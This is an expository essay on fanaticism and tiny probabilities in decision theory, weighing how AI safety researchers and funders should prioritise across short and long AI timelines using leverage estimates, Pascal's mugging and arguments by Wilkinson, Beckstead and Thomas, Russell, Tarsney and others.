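# Fanaticism and tiny probabilities in the case for high-leverage AI safety work

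## What a leverage argument says and why it is called fanatical

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Its researchers, policy staff and donors have to plan without knowing how the technology will develop. Powerful AI might arrive within two or three years, from a company and a technique that are already well known, or it might take decades and come from somewhere else. A plan that suits one of these futures often does little in the other, so someone with one career or a fixed budget has to choose which to prepare for. Preparing for a less likely future may do more good in expectation if the same work would achieve far more there.

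Critics reply that leverage arguments like this one let improbable worlds with enormous stakes determine what people do, a pattern philosophers call fanaticism.

### Probability times leverage

The argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. According to expected value theory, one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is greater. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes this theory as a common view in decision theory and the ethics of risk.

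Leverage is the expected good that a given effort does if a particular scenario is the actual one. To find out what the effort is worth overall, one multiplies its leverage in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and adds up the results:

expected value = (probability of scenario 1 × leverage in scenario 1) + (probability of scenario 2 × leverage in scenario 2) + …

Suppose AI timelines, meaning the time until AI reaches some threshold of capability, have a 0.2 probability of being short and a 0.8 probability of being long. Suppose also that work aimed at either scenario helps only in that scenario, and that long-timeline work does one unit of good if timelines are long. The expected value of long-timeline work is then 0.8. Because long timelines are four times as likely, short-timeline work has a higher expected value only if its leverage is more than four times as high. Its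 expected value would be 0.6 with three times the leverage and 1.0 with five times.

Work usually helps in more than one scenario, and even a small benefit in a second scenario can change which work is better. If the short-timeline work with a leverage of three also did 0.3 units of good under long timelines, that would add 0.24 and bring its total to 0.84, enough to make it the better option.

### The dispute over timelines

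The usual argument for focusing on short timelines is that few other people will have had time to work on the problem, and that AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives quickly. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept both points but argue that they leave out a large part of the calculation. They compare scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work against takeover, they split leverage into two factors: how much the work lowers the risk of takeover, and how good the future would be without one. For example, averting an AI takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize power.

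Let P be the probability of avoiding AI takeover and V the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The forum copy of the note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives a scale for V from 0, for a future under AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. Work that raises P to P′ has a leverage of (P′ − P) × V. Work that raises V to V′ without changing P, for instance by preventing a coup, has a leverage of P × (V′ − V).

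MacAskill and Taylor each estimated V by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on the rows above it going well.

| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
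| empowering people whose values are good enough | 57% | 65% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future (V) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

On Taylor's numbers the future is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as in 2027. On MacAskill's it is worth 1.54 times as much. The two disagree by a factor of almost five about how good the 2027 future would be, mostly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about whose values will prevail, but a comparison between scenarios needs only the ratio, and there they are fairly close. Both rate 2045 below 2035, chiefly because they expect authoritarian governments, China's in particular, to have more influence by then. (Taylor's figure for 2045 is 0.14, although the four inputs she lists multiply to about 0.157.)

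A worker who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the earlier date to have the higher leverage. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could achieve the larger reduction, and advise them to focus on the shorter timelines. They advise funders to focus closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly, and a slower transition might allow funders to hire large numbers of human-level AI workers for safety research. They tentatively suggest timelines as long as 2045 for people who work on the quality of the future beyond takeover.

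These comparisons cover only leverage and still have to be combined with the probabilities of the scenarios. If the 2035 scenario were four times as likely as the 2027 one, then on Taylor's numbers the same worker would have to reduce risk about 5.2 times as much in the 2027 scenario to do as much good, and about 6.2 times as much on MacAskill's. The two call several of their inputs "illegible guesses" and warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the 2027 future on top. That seems right, because an advantage of 1.3 or 1.5 is well within the error to expect from such guesses. Taylor and MacAskill consider the ranking less important than the conceptual point that the value of what one saves belongs in the calculation.

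In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney observes that the case for focusing on short or long timelines can depend on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely may find most of the remaining risk in unusually short timelines, which is a reason to concentrate there. Someone who thinks it very likely may conclude that humanity probably survives only if timelines are long, so effort counts for more in those worlds. Delaney finds the reasons for shorter timelines a bit stronger and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will have arrived.

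The philosopher Toby Ord argued in March 2026 that people should plan for a broad range of AI timelines rather than choose between short and long ones, because well-informed forecasters disagree and many of them individually spread their probability over decades. His own median date for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He favours hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. But he suspects that people already in the field may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it, and that they underrate slow projects such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book needs about five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years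 at about one in five, so a book project keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

Ord's argument is consistent with the leverage formula. He accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He objects to planning for only one date.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments that most people should still focus on short timelines because those timelines have more leverage. Besides neglect, he argued that people can target their work better when the world has changed less, that short timelines are riskier and there is usually more to gain in riskier worlds, and that working on something near-term guards against certain biases. He also expects short-timeline work to remain more useful if timelines turn out long than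 long-timeline work would be if they turn out short. But he put the probability of full automation of AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. At 50%, the argument hardly needs leverage, because the short-timeline scenario takes priority at any leverage ratio above one.

A later essay, *Timelines to what* (2026), from the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, combines Ord's broad distribution with Greenblatt's case for leverage. It starts from Greenblatt's rough estimate that, weighted by importance, 15% of the decisions that shape AI's effects will fall before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% afterwards. The author triples the weight of the first period, divides the weight of the last by three, and rescales the total to 100%, which gives shares of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

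The essay applies these weights to a choice about a master's degree that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make its holder 40% more effective until 2036. Before weighting, the degree loses 15 points during those two years and gains 40% of the next 45, or 18, so it comes out slightly ahead. After weighting, it loses 44 points and gains about 17. The weights therefore reverse the result, but they came from answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the author concedes that they may be "totally wrong".

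### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some large enough good at that probability is better. Wilkinson states it with two options. The safe one yields a value v for certain, and the risky one yields a value V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. According to fanaticism, however small ε is and however large v is, some finite V makes the risky option better.

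Anyone who ranks options by expected value, and who thinks that outcomes can be better without limit, has to accept fanaticism. A probability ε of a prize V has an expected value of ε × V, which exceeds the value of a sure good v whenever V is larger than v divided by ε. If ε is one in a trillion, the prize only has to be a little over a trillion times the size of the sure good. A person can also accept fanaticism without accepting expected value theory as a whole. Kowalczyk notes in *Saving Fanaticism* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally used the word for the view that any chance of an infinite good beats any finite one. The present definition does not require infinite goods. Anti-fanatics hold that probabilities below some size can carry only limited weight, whatever the stakes.

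The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, a relative of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. The wager argues that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the mugging in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very fast growth. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger still.

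Yudkowsky worried that the mugger's threat does not become less believable fast enough as the number in it grows. He was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis loses probability with every bit added to the shortest computer program that generates it. A short program can specify a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky feared that an AI that worked strictly by such a formula would have nothing to override the result. He had no solution, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

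Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue and replaced the threat with a promise. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to return the next day with many times its value. Pascal refuses because he gives the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping a modest promise, and a much lower chance of delivering 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will honour any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 happy days, minus the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

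When the mugger offered money, Pascal could lower his probability as the promise grew. He lost that defence when he later agreed to a single probability for every possible promise. He had also told the mugger that he valued each extra happy day as much as the last, without limit, and had no aversion to risk.

In a choice like the mugger's, one world is almost certain, and work aimed at it does one unit of good. Another world has a probability of one in a trillion, but its stakes are a quadrillion times larger, so work aimed at it would do a quadrillion units of good if that world were real. The expected value of that work is a quadrillion divided by a trillion, or 1,000, against roughly 1 for the ordinary world. This margin is far wider than the one for short timelines with a leverage ratio of five. Yet someone who prepares for short timelines at a probability of one in five has a fair chance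 of being in the world they prepared for, while someone who prepares for the trillion-to-one world will almost certainly achieve nothing.

Critics call the argument fanatical because multiplying probability by leverage sets no cutoff between a probability of one in five and one in a trillion, and the stakes people attach to human extinction are large enough to compensate for very small probabilities. Kowalczyk cites a suggestion of Bostrom's, which Bostrom does not necessarily endorse, that if humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percent might be a hundred times as important as saving a million lives directly. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to existential risk research instead of magic.

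People who argue about this tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether fanaticism is an error. Wilkinson, for one, thinks that rejecting it leads to worse problems than accepting it. The second is whether leverage arguments are fanatical, which depends on how small the probabilities in actual AI safety decisions are, including the probability that one person's work changes the outcome. The third is whether anyone can trust the estimates. A leverage ratio of five may be a bad guess even when every probability involved is as high as one in five. Someone can therefore consistently reject fanaticism and accept the case for short-timeline work, or accept fanaticism and reject that case because the estimates are poor.

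## The case for letting tiny probabilities decide

A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one more death with the money. The second funds speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be ubiquitous in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, our descendants might use positronium to run infinitely many blissful lives, and there is a tiny probability that they would do so only because of this donation. Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's Wager, because the physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed positronium as a medium for computation.

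Expected value theory favours the research, even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, since the donor will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. He still defends choosing the research, using arguments that do not assume expected value theory and need only very large finite prizes.

He starts with reasons to distrust the intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk at all. If people round 1% down to zero, their sense that 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ should count for nothing is poor evidence. But these experiments mostly show people ignoring risks that plainly matter, and it is less clear that they discredit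 the intuition about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few choices for such long shots ever to succeed. Wilkinson grants that the objection has some force when only one's own life is at stake. But how well the world goes depends on countless agents, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. This reply works only if the gambles are largely independent, and in Dyson's Wager they are not, because every donation to positronium research fails if the universe has the wrong structure.

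The philosopher Nicholas Smith raises another objection. He argues that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so any decision rule must tolerate a small error. In his view, people may therefore ignore outcomes whose probability is within that error of zero. Wilkinson replies that a rule allowing this would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore probabilities below some threshold, they may then also ignore those below twice the threshold, then three times, and eventually all probabilities.

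### Fifty thousand good trades

The best-known argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that will almost certainly not work, and dies that night.

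The probability that the ticket works is about 37% after 1,000 swaps and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. After all 50,000 it is about 1.9 × 10⁻²² (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰), which agrees with the paper's figure of less than one chance in 10²¹. The expected number of years grows 9.99-fold with every swap and ends at about 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸. Someone who maximises expected years would therefore accept every offer, but people who reject that theory can also find each swap attractive.

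From this case Beckstead and Thomas derive a trilemma. Every way of ranking uncertain options must have at least one of these features:

- **Recklessness:** a large enough reward can justify any odds, which is essentially fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in the size of a reward can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

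If timidity is false, a large enough increase in a reward always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. We can then start with any sure reward, lower its probability slightly, and raise its size enough to make the new option better. A finite number of such steps brings the probability down to any positive level, however small. Each option is better than the one before, so if "better than" is transitive, the last is better than the first, which is what recklessness means.

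The simplest reply is to deny that every step is an improvement. Wilkinson, who gives a version of the argument, concedes that this may not seem much to give up. There would then be some threshold, perhaps vague or unknown, below which no reward could compensate for a further loss of probability. The argument therefore does not prove fanaticism, but it weakens the intuitive case against it, because opponents must also reject something that looks obvious. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it fair to treat the paradox as some evidence against it.

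### The price of timidity

Beckstead and Thomas then argue that timidity is harder to accept than it first appears. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might think this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose engineers redesign the mechanism to save 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. That looks like a clear improvement. The next redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 redesigns, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if the mechanism malfunctions. To keep the original verdict, the timid person has to say that at least one redesign was not an improvement, even though it multiplied the number of lives saved when the mechanism works by ten and at worst cost one life.

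Some timid theories, such as those that put an upper limit on value, have other problems. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years would bring a life very close to the limit, and someone must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On such a theory, they should prefer the first. The odds are even, so this caution has nothing to do with tiny probabilities.

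Tiny probabilities can also decide choices when there is a limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that someone forged the records of its happy past. If the records are genuine, the world's total value is already near the limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records are forged.

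Beckstead and Thomas also argue that someone who believes in timidity might still have to act recklessly. Many philosophers would treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility. Suppose a person does this, and also prefers one option to another whenever some theory they give credence to ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Their overall utility function is then a weighted sum of the functions of all those theories. If even one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so the slightest credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. They accept that this could instead be read as an objection to handling moral uncertainty in this way. A person who acts on the theory they find most credible avoids the result.

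### Rankings that change with scale

Wilkinson's next argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two options by the same positive number should not change which is better. Someone who rejects fanaticism might hold that saving 100 people for sure is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. If they also think a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people is better than saving one person for sure, multiplying both values by 100 commits them to ranking a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 trillion above saving 100 for sure, which contradicts their first judgment.

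They could avoid this by refusing to give up any sure benefit, however small, for a one-in-a-million chance of anything. But in a series of closely spaced probabilities from one in a million up to certainty, there must then be two neighbouring probabilities such that no good at the lower one, however large, is better than any good at the higher one. Otherwise one could move down the series step by step, as the dying person did, and arrive at fanaticism. Since the steps can be as small as one likes, someone who refuses the gamble would have to prefer a minuscule benefit to an astronomical one because it was imperceptibly more likely.

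Opponents do best to reject Scale Independence. Expected utility theory allows a person's attitude to risk to vary with the stakes, and any theory that caps utility violates Scale Independence. Wilkinson objects that moral value has no natural unit, so a ranking should not depend on the size of the numbers. This objection seems inadequate, because saving 100 people differs from saving one in any unit, and a person can respond to that difference without treating any unit as special.

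An opponent of the ladder argument might add that fanatics are also sensitive to tiny differences, because raising a probability from zero to almost zero can reverse their ranking of the options. Wilkinson replies that going from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, while neighbouring rungs differ only in degree.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Timid people also have to let events they cannot affect influence what they choose. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options by the number of happy lives that exist in each case:

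| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | n | n | 0 |
| Option C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Let q be less than a trillionth of p, and N a trillion times n. Compared with option B, option C greatly increases the number of lives but slightly lowers the chance of there being any, from p + q to p. A timid theory implies that C is not better in some case of this form. Suppose that, in such a case, the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy and would exist whichever option one chose. Then B creates n lives with probability q, while C creates a trillion times as many with more than a trillion times the probability, yet the timid theory still implies that C is not better.

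Wilkinson makes a related point by adapting the Egyptology objection, which was originally an argument against judging outcomes by average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to create a new person depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson's version starts from Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two options should not change their ranking. Anyone who denies this principle may have to study how the ancient Egyptians lived before making a choice that cannot affect them.

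Someone who accepts Background Independence but rejects fanaticism still faces a milder problem, caused by uncertainty about how much value ancient Egypt contained. Suppose a safe bet is certain to save one life, and a long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a vast good. The safe bet brings the world up to a given level of total value only if the world would otherwise have fallen short by one life or less. The long shot does so in about a millionth of all the cases where the world would have fallen short, however large the shortfall. If the uncertainty about Egypt spans a million lives or more, and extreme values are likely enough, the long shot has the better chance of reaching any given level.

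The long shot then stochastically dominates the safe bet, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Very few decision theorists deny that a dominant option is better. The anti-fanatic must therefore choose the long shot because they are ignorant about Egypt, even though, on their view, nothing they could learn about Egypt would justify that choice. Wilkinson adds that this may happen often, citing the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is of the kind that makes long shots dominant, at least when their odds are one in a billion or better. If so, people who reject fanaticism would still make many choices that look fanatical.

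The best reply is that fanatics cannot keep remote events out of their decisions either. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) identifies Separability as the general principle behind the galaxy argument. Under Separability, adding the same distant prospect to two options should never change which is better. Russell proves that if the number of happy lives is all that matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

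Suppose a lottery W tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates two happy lives if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. By Separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y can depend on an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice W's result minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, and together they always create twice W's result, just as two copies of W do. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than an identical outcome.

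Russell notes that restricting Separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But people find Separability attractive because they think distant events should not matter, and that reason supports the unrestricted version just as well. Since the unrestricted version fails, the restricted one is much less convincing.

### Choosing against what one would learn

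Wilkinson considers his Indology objection even more serious. He moves the uncertainty from Egypt to the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists know less, and supposes that years of research would reveal exactly how much value it contained. Before doing the research, the anti-fanatic must prefer the long shot, because it stochastically dominates the safe bet. Afterwards, whatever the research reveals, Background Independence and the rejection of fanaticism imply that the long shot is no better. The anti-fanatic knows this in advance but must still prefer the long shot until the research is done. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

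The objection relies on Russell's principle of Negative Reflection: if one option would not be better than another after learning the answer to some question, whatever that answer was, then it is not better now. He proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. A fanatic can build a gamble with ever larger prizes that is better than any of its own possible outcomes. If two independent gambles of this kind differ only in that one has slightly better prizes, that one is better in advance. Yet whatever result it yields will be no better than the other gamble. Fanatics therefore also reject rankings that they know they would adopt after learning more. The premises of the Indology argument thus contradict one another.

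Russell shows that this argument, too, can be repaired. Together with Background Independence and some further assumptions, a weaker principle that covers only questions with finitely many possible answers implies that fanaticism is true about enormous gains, enormous losses, or both. He calls the result "unstable" because the general principles count against fanaticism while their restricted versions support it, and he does not take a side. His analysis removes most of the advantage Wilkinson claims for fanaticism when he concludes that rejecting it is worse than accepting it, but it does not refute fanaticism.

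### A chance for everyone

Kowalczyk gives a newer argument that applies only to rescues. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose first that the captain does not know who is where, and that each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Going to the small island gives each person a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. Going to the large island gives each person a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. The large island seems the better choice because going there gives everyone a better chance.

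It should not matter who the survivors are, so the same choice should still be better when the captain does know. The reasoning works for any numbers as long as the large island offers more expected survivors, so with a large enough population it justifies choosing that island however low the odds of success. It never requires anyone to trade a probable benefit for an improbable larger one. Even people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives can agree that a higher chance of survival is better than a lower one.

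This argument also leads to contradictions when there are infinitely many possible people. Kowalczyk replies that "better" may have no settled meaning in those cases, much as "equally numerous" has none for infinite collections on some accounts. He adds that fanaticism about rescues holds however the meaning of "better" is settled. But one can also resist the argument in the finite case. Going to the small island guarantees that somebody survives, while going to the large one leaves a two-in-three chance that everybody dies. Someone who wants to avoid that outcome may accept a lower chance of survival for each individual, and a similar concern leads many people to reject fanaticism.

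### What would follow for AI safety

Russell stresses that these puzzles matter for real decisions, such as whether to spend money on very slightly reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI, pandemics or climate change when the same money could prevent thousands of cases of malaria. If fanaticism is true, nobody can reject spending it on risk reduction merely because doing so will almost certainly achieve nothing. A critic would have to dispute the size of the stakes or the estimated probability, or show that another use of the money is better.

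The last of these could be a problem for AI safety itself. Even if *some* prize would justify any odds, preventing an AI takeover may not be a large enough prize to justify the odds a particular project faces. A donor who accepts long shots in principle also has to compare AI safety with even longer ones, including research on positronium. And the conclusion is about which option is better, whereas showing what anyone ought to do takes further and more controversial premises, as Kowalczyk points out about his own argument.

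Even a convinced fanatic would need good estimates. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, or 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's figure could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, and the donor cannot tell whether the gamble is better than saving one person for sure.

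## The case for limiting the weight of tiny probabilities

In one thought experiment, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers over a billion years, the chance of ever seeing heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because he maximises expected value.

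*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) uses this story to argue against the idea that maximising expected value is the best policy in the long run. Even over the story's billion years, refusing every time is almost certain to turn out better. Making 20 million attempts barely improves the odds, so Wilkinson's hope that some long shots will succeed if everyone takes them does not help either.

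A fanatic can reply that intuitions about googolplexes are worthless. The more formal case against fanaticism does not rely on them.

### A gamble better than all its prizes

The St Petersburg game works like Russell's coin-tossing lottery W. Suppose it saves two people if the first toss lands heads, and the number saved doubles with each extra toss needed to get heads. Each possible ending adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8, …), and because there are infinitely many possible endings, the expected value is infinite.

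The game always saves a finite number of people, and usually a small one. The chance of saving more than 1,000 people is 1 in 512, and the chance of saving more than a million is 1 in 524,288. Someone who maximises expected lives still prefers the game to saving 1,024 people for sure. To prefer it, they have to count more than 1,024 possible endings, the last of which has a probability below 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

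Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, shows that fanatics who reject expected value theory have the same problem. Fanaticism implies that, for any prize and any small probability, there is a larger prize that is better at that probability than the first prize is for certain. Each prize in the game can therefore be made large enough that the small chance of winning it is alone better than getting the previous prize for certain. The whole game is then better than any prize it can pay out.

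Russell used such a gamble to show that fanatics reject rankings they know they would adopt after learning more. Tarsney turns it into a sequence of choices that ends badly. A donor chooses between two tickets whose payoffs depend on when a blue coin first lands tails. The small ticket saves 4, 8, 16, … people and the large one saves 8, 16, 32, …, so the large ticket always saves twice as many. But after seeing the result, anyone who picked the large ticket may swap it for a green ticket, which saves 2, 4, 8, … people depending on a separate coin that hasn't been tossed yet.

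A fanatic prefers the green ticket to any known result, so they will swap the large blue ticket for it however the blue coin lands. They can foresee this swap, so picking the large blue ticket amounts to picking the green one, which is worse than the small blue ticket. They therefore pick the small blue ticket and save half as many people as they would have by keeping the large one.

The fanatic could resolve in advance to keep the large ticket. Tarsney doubts that a past plan has authority over a person's present preferences when neither is irrational. He thinks fanatics do better to accept that no rule can protect people from such losses when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. That reply is reasonable and fits how fanatics defend their own arguments, several of which also lead to contradictions in infinite cases. But fanatics would still be recommending a choice that is certain to turn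 out worse than another they could have made.

Tarsney also gives a positive reason to care about more than expected value. Suppose a black hole will destroy Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two starships. The first works only if the universe is vast and holds millions of other civilisations. The second works only if the universe is small and humans are almost certainly alone. Both possibilities are equally likely, and the choice does not change any individual's chances in life. Tarsney finds it reasonable to build the second ship, even at some extra cost, because intelligent life will then very probably survive somewhere. Kowalczyk's rescue argument rules out this preference because it compares options person by person.

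### Utility with a ceiling

The standard way to limit the weight of tiny probabilities is to replace value with utility, a number that represents how much an outcome counts in a person's risky choices. Under expected utility theory, people should maximise expected utility, but utility can level off as the number of lives saved grows instead of rising in proportion to it.

For example, let the utility of saving *n* people be *n* divided by (*n* + 1,000,000). Saving more people is always better, but utility never reaches 1. Saving 1,000 people for sure has a utility of about 0.001. A one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people, however large, has an expected utility below 0.000001, so saving the 1,000 is better. The St Petersburg game is now worth about as much as saving 19 people for sure, and the trick with the green ticket no longer works.

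Such a function makes people extremely cautious about outcomes near the ceiling, even when the odds are fifty-fifty. Beckstead and Thomas raise this as one of their objections to timidity. Kosonen adds that if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it, a bounded theory sometimes implies choosing an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people. It is also hard to say where the ceiling should be. The million in the example is arbitrary, and a function that treats all lives equally up to some incomprehensibly large number is also bounded, but it would give the same answers as expected value theory in any choice a person might face.

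### Ignoring small probabilities

The other approach is to ignore small probabilities altogether, an idea that goes back at least to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. A flat cutoff does not work because it can exclude every possible outcome. In a lottery with a billion equally likely outcomes, for example, a cutoff of one in a million would exclude them all. A better version, tail discounting, ignores only the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to a set total probability at each end, such as 0.01%.

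Tail discounting can lead people to accept a worse option when they choose in stages. Suppose a rescue machine has a 1% chance of starting. If it starts, its operator will choose between saving 10 people for sure and a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million. The operator would then gamble, because 1 in 1,000 is well above the cutoff for ignoring a probability. Before the machine starts, however, the gamble has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving anyone, so the operator ignores it and would rather save the 10. Knowing that they will gamble if the machine starts, they accept a deal that commits it to saving nine people, even though choosing the sure rescue would have given them the same chance of saving 10.

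Philosophers call a sequence of choices like this a money pump. This one exploits a violation of Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of them is better. Kosonen calls the Independence Money Pump a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities. It also weakens the case for discounting as an alternative to fanaticism, because the operator loses out in a simple choice with a handful of outcomes, while the fanatic loses out only when offered a gamble with infinitely many prizes.

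### Small changes to large risks

Bounded utility and tail discounting both limit how much a tiny chance of a huge prize can count against a sure good. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that real choices seldom have this form. A voter's candidate already has a middling chance of winning, and the vote raises it slightly. Similarly, humanity already has some chance of surviving the century, and a donation might raise it very slightly. In both cases, the change in probability is tiny, but the probabilities before and after it are not.

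Tail discounting has no effect on the value of slightly reducing a risk that is well above the discounting threshold. Suppose a project would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%. Someone who ignores the worst 0.01% of outcomes still counts a 0.99% risk, and the project reduces that by the full 0.0001 percentage points. They therefore give the project as much weight as an expected value maximiser would.

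Bounded utility can give just as much weight to tiny probabilities. With the function above, suppose extinction has a value of zero and survival means an enormous number of future lives. If humanity survives, utility is almost 1 and saving another 1,000 people adds practically nothing, so those lives count only if humanity dies out. If the risk of extinction is 1%, reducing it by one in 100,000 is therefore worth as much as saving 1,000 people for sure. The reduction needed is smaller when the risk is lower. If the risk is one in a million, a reduction of one in a billion is worth as much as saving those 1,000 people.

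An anti-fanatic could adopt a stricter rule, under which a sure benefit of some size is always better than a small enough change in probability, whatever the stakes and the baseline risk. Tarsney proves that a rule like this leads to cyclic preferences.

Suppose that, under the rule, saving one more person for sure is always better than a one-in-1,000 chance of saving any number more. A machine draws one of 1,000 equally likely tickets, each of which saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change ticket 1 so that it saves only one person, and to raise every other ticket to 1,001. Both versions can be compared with a third machine, whose ticket 1 saves nobody and whose other tickets each save 1,000. The engineer's version saves one more person than the third machine whichever ticket is drawn, while the original adds only a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,000 more. Under the rule, the engineer's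 version is therefore better.

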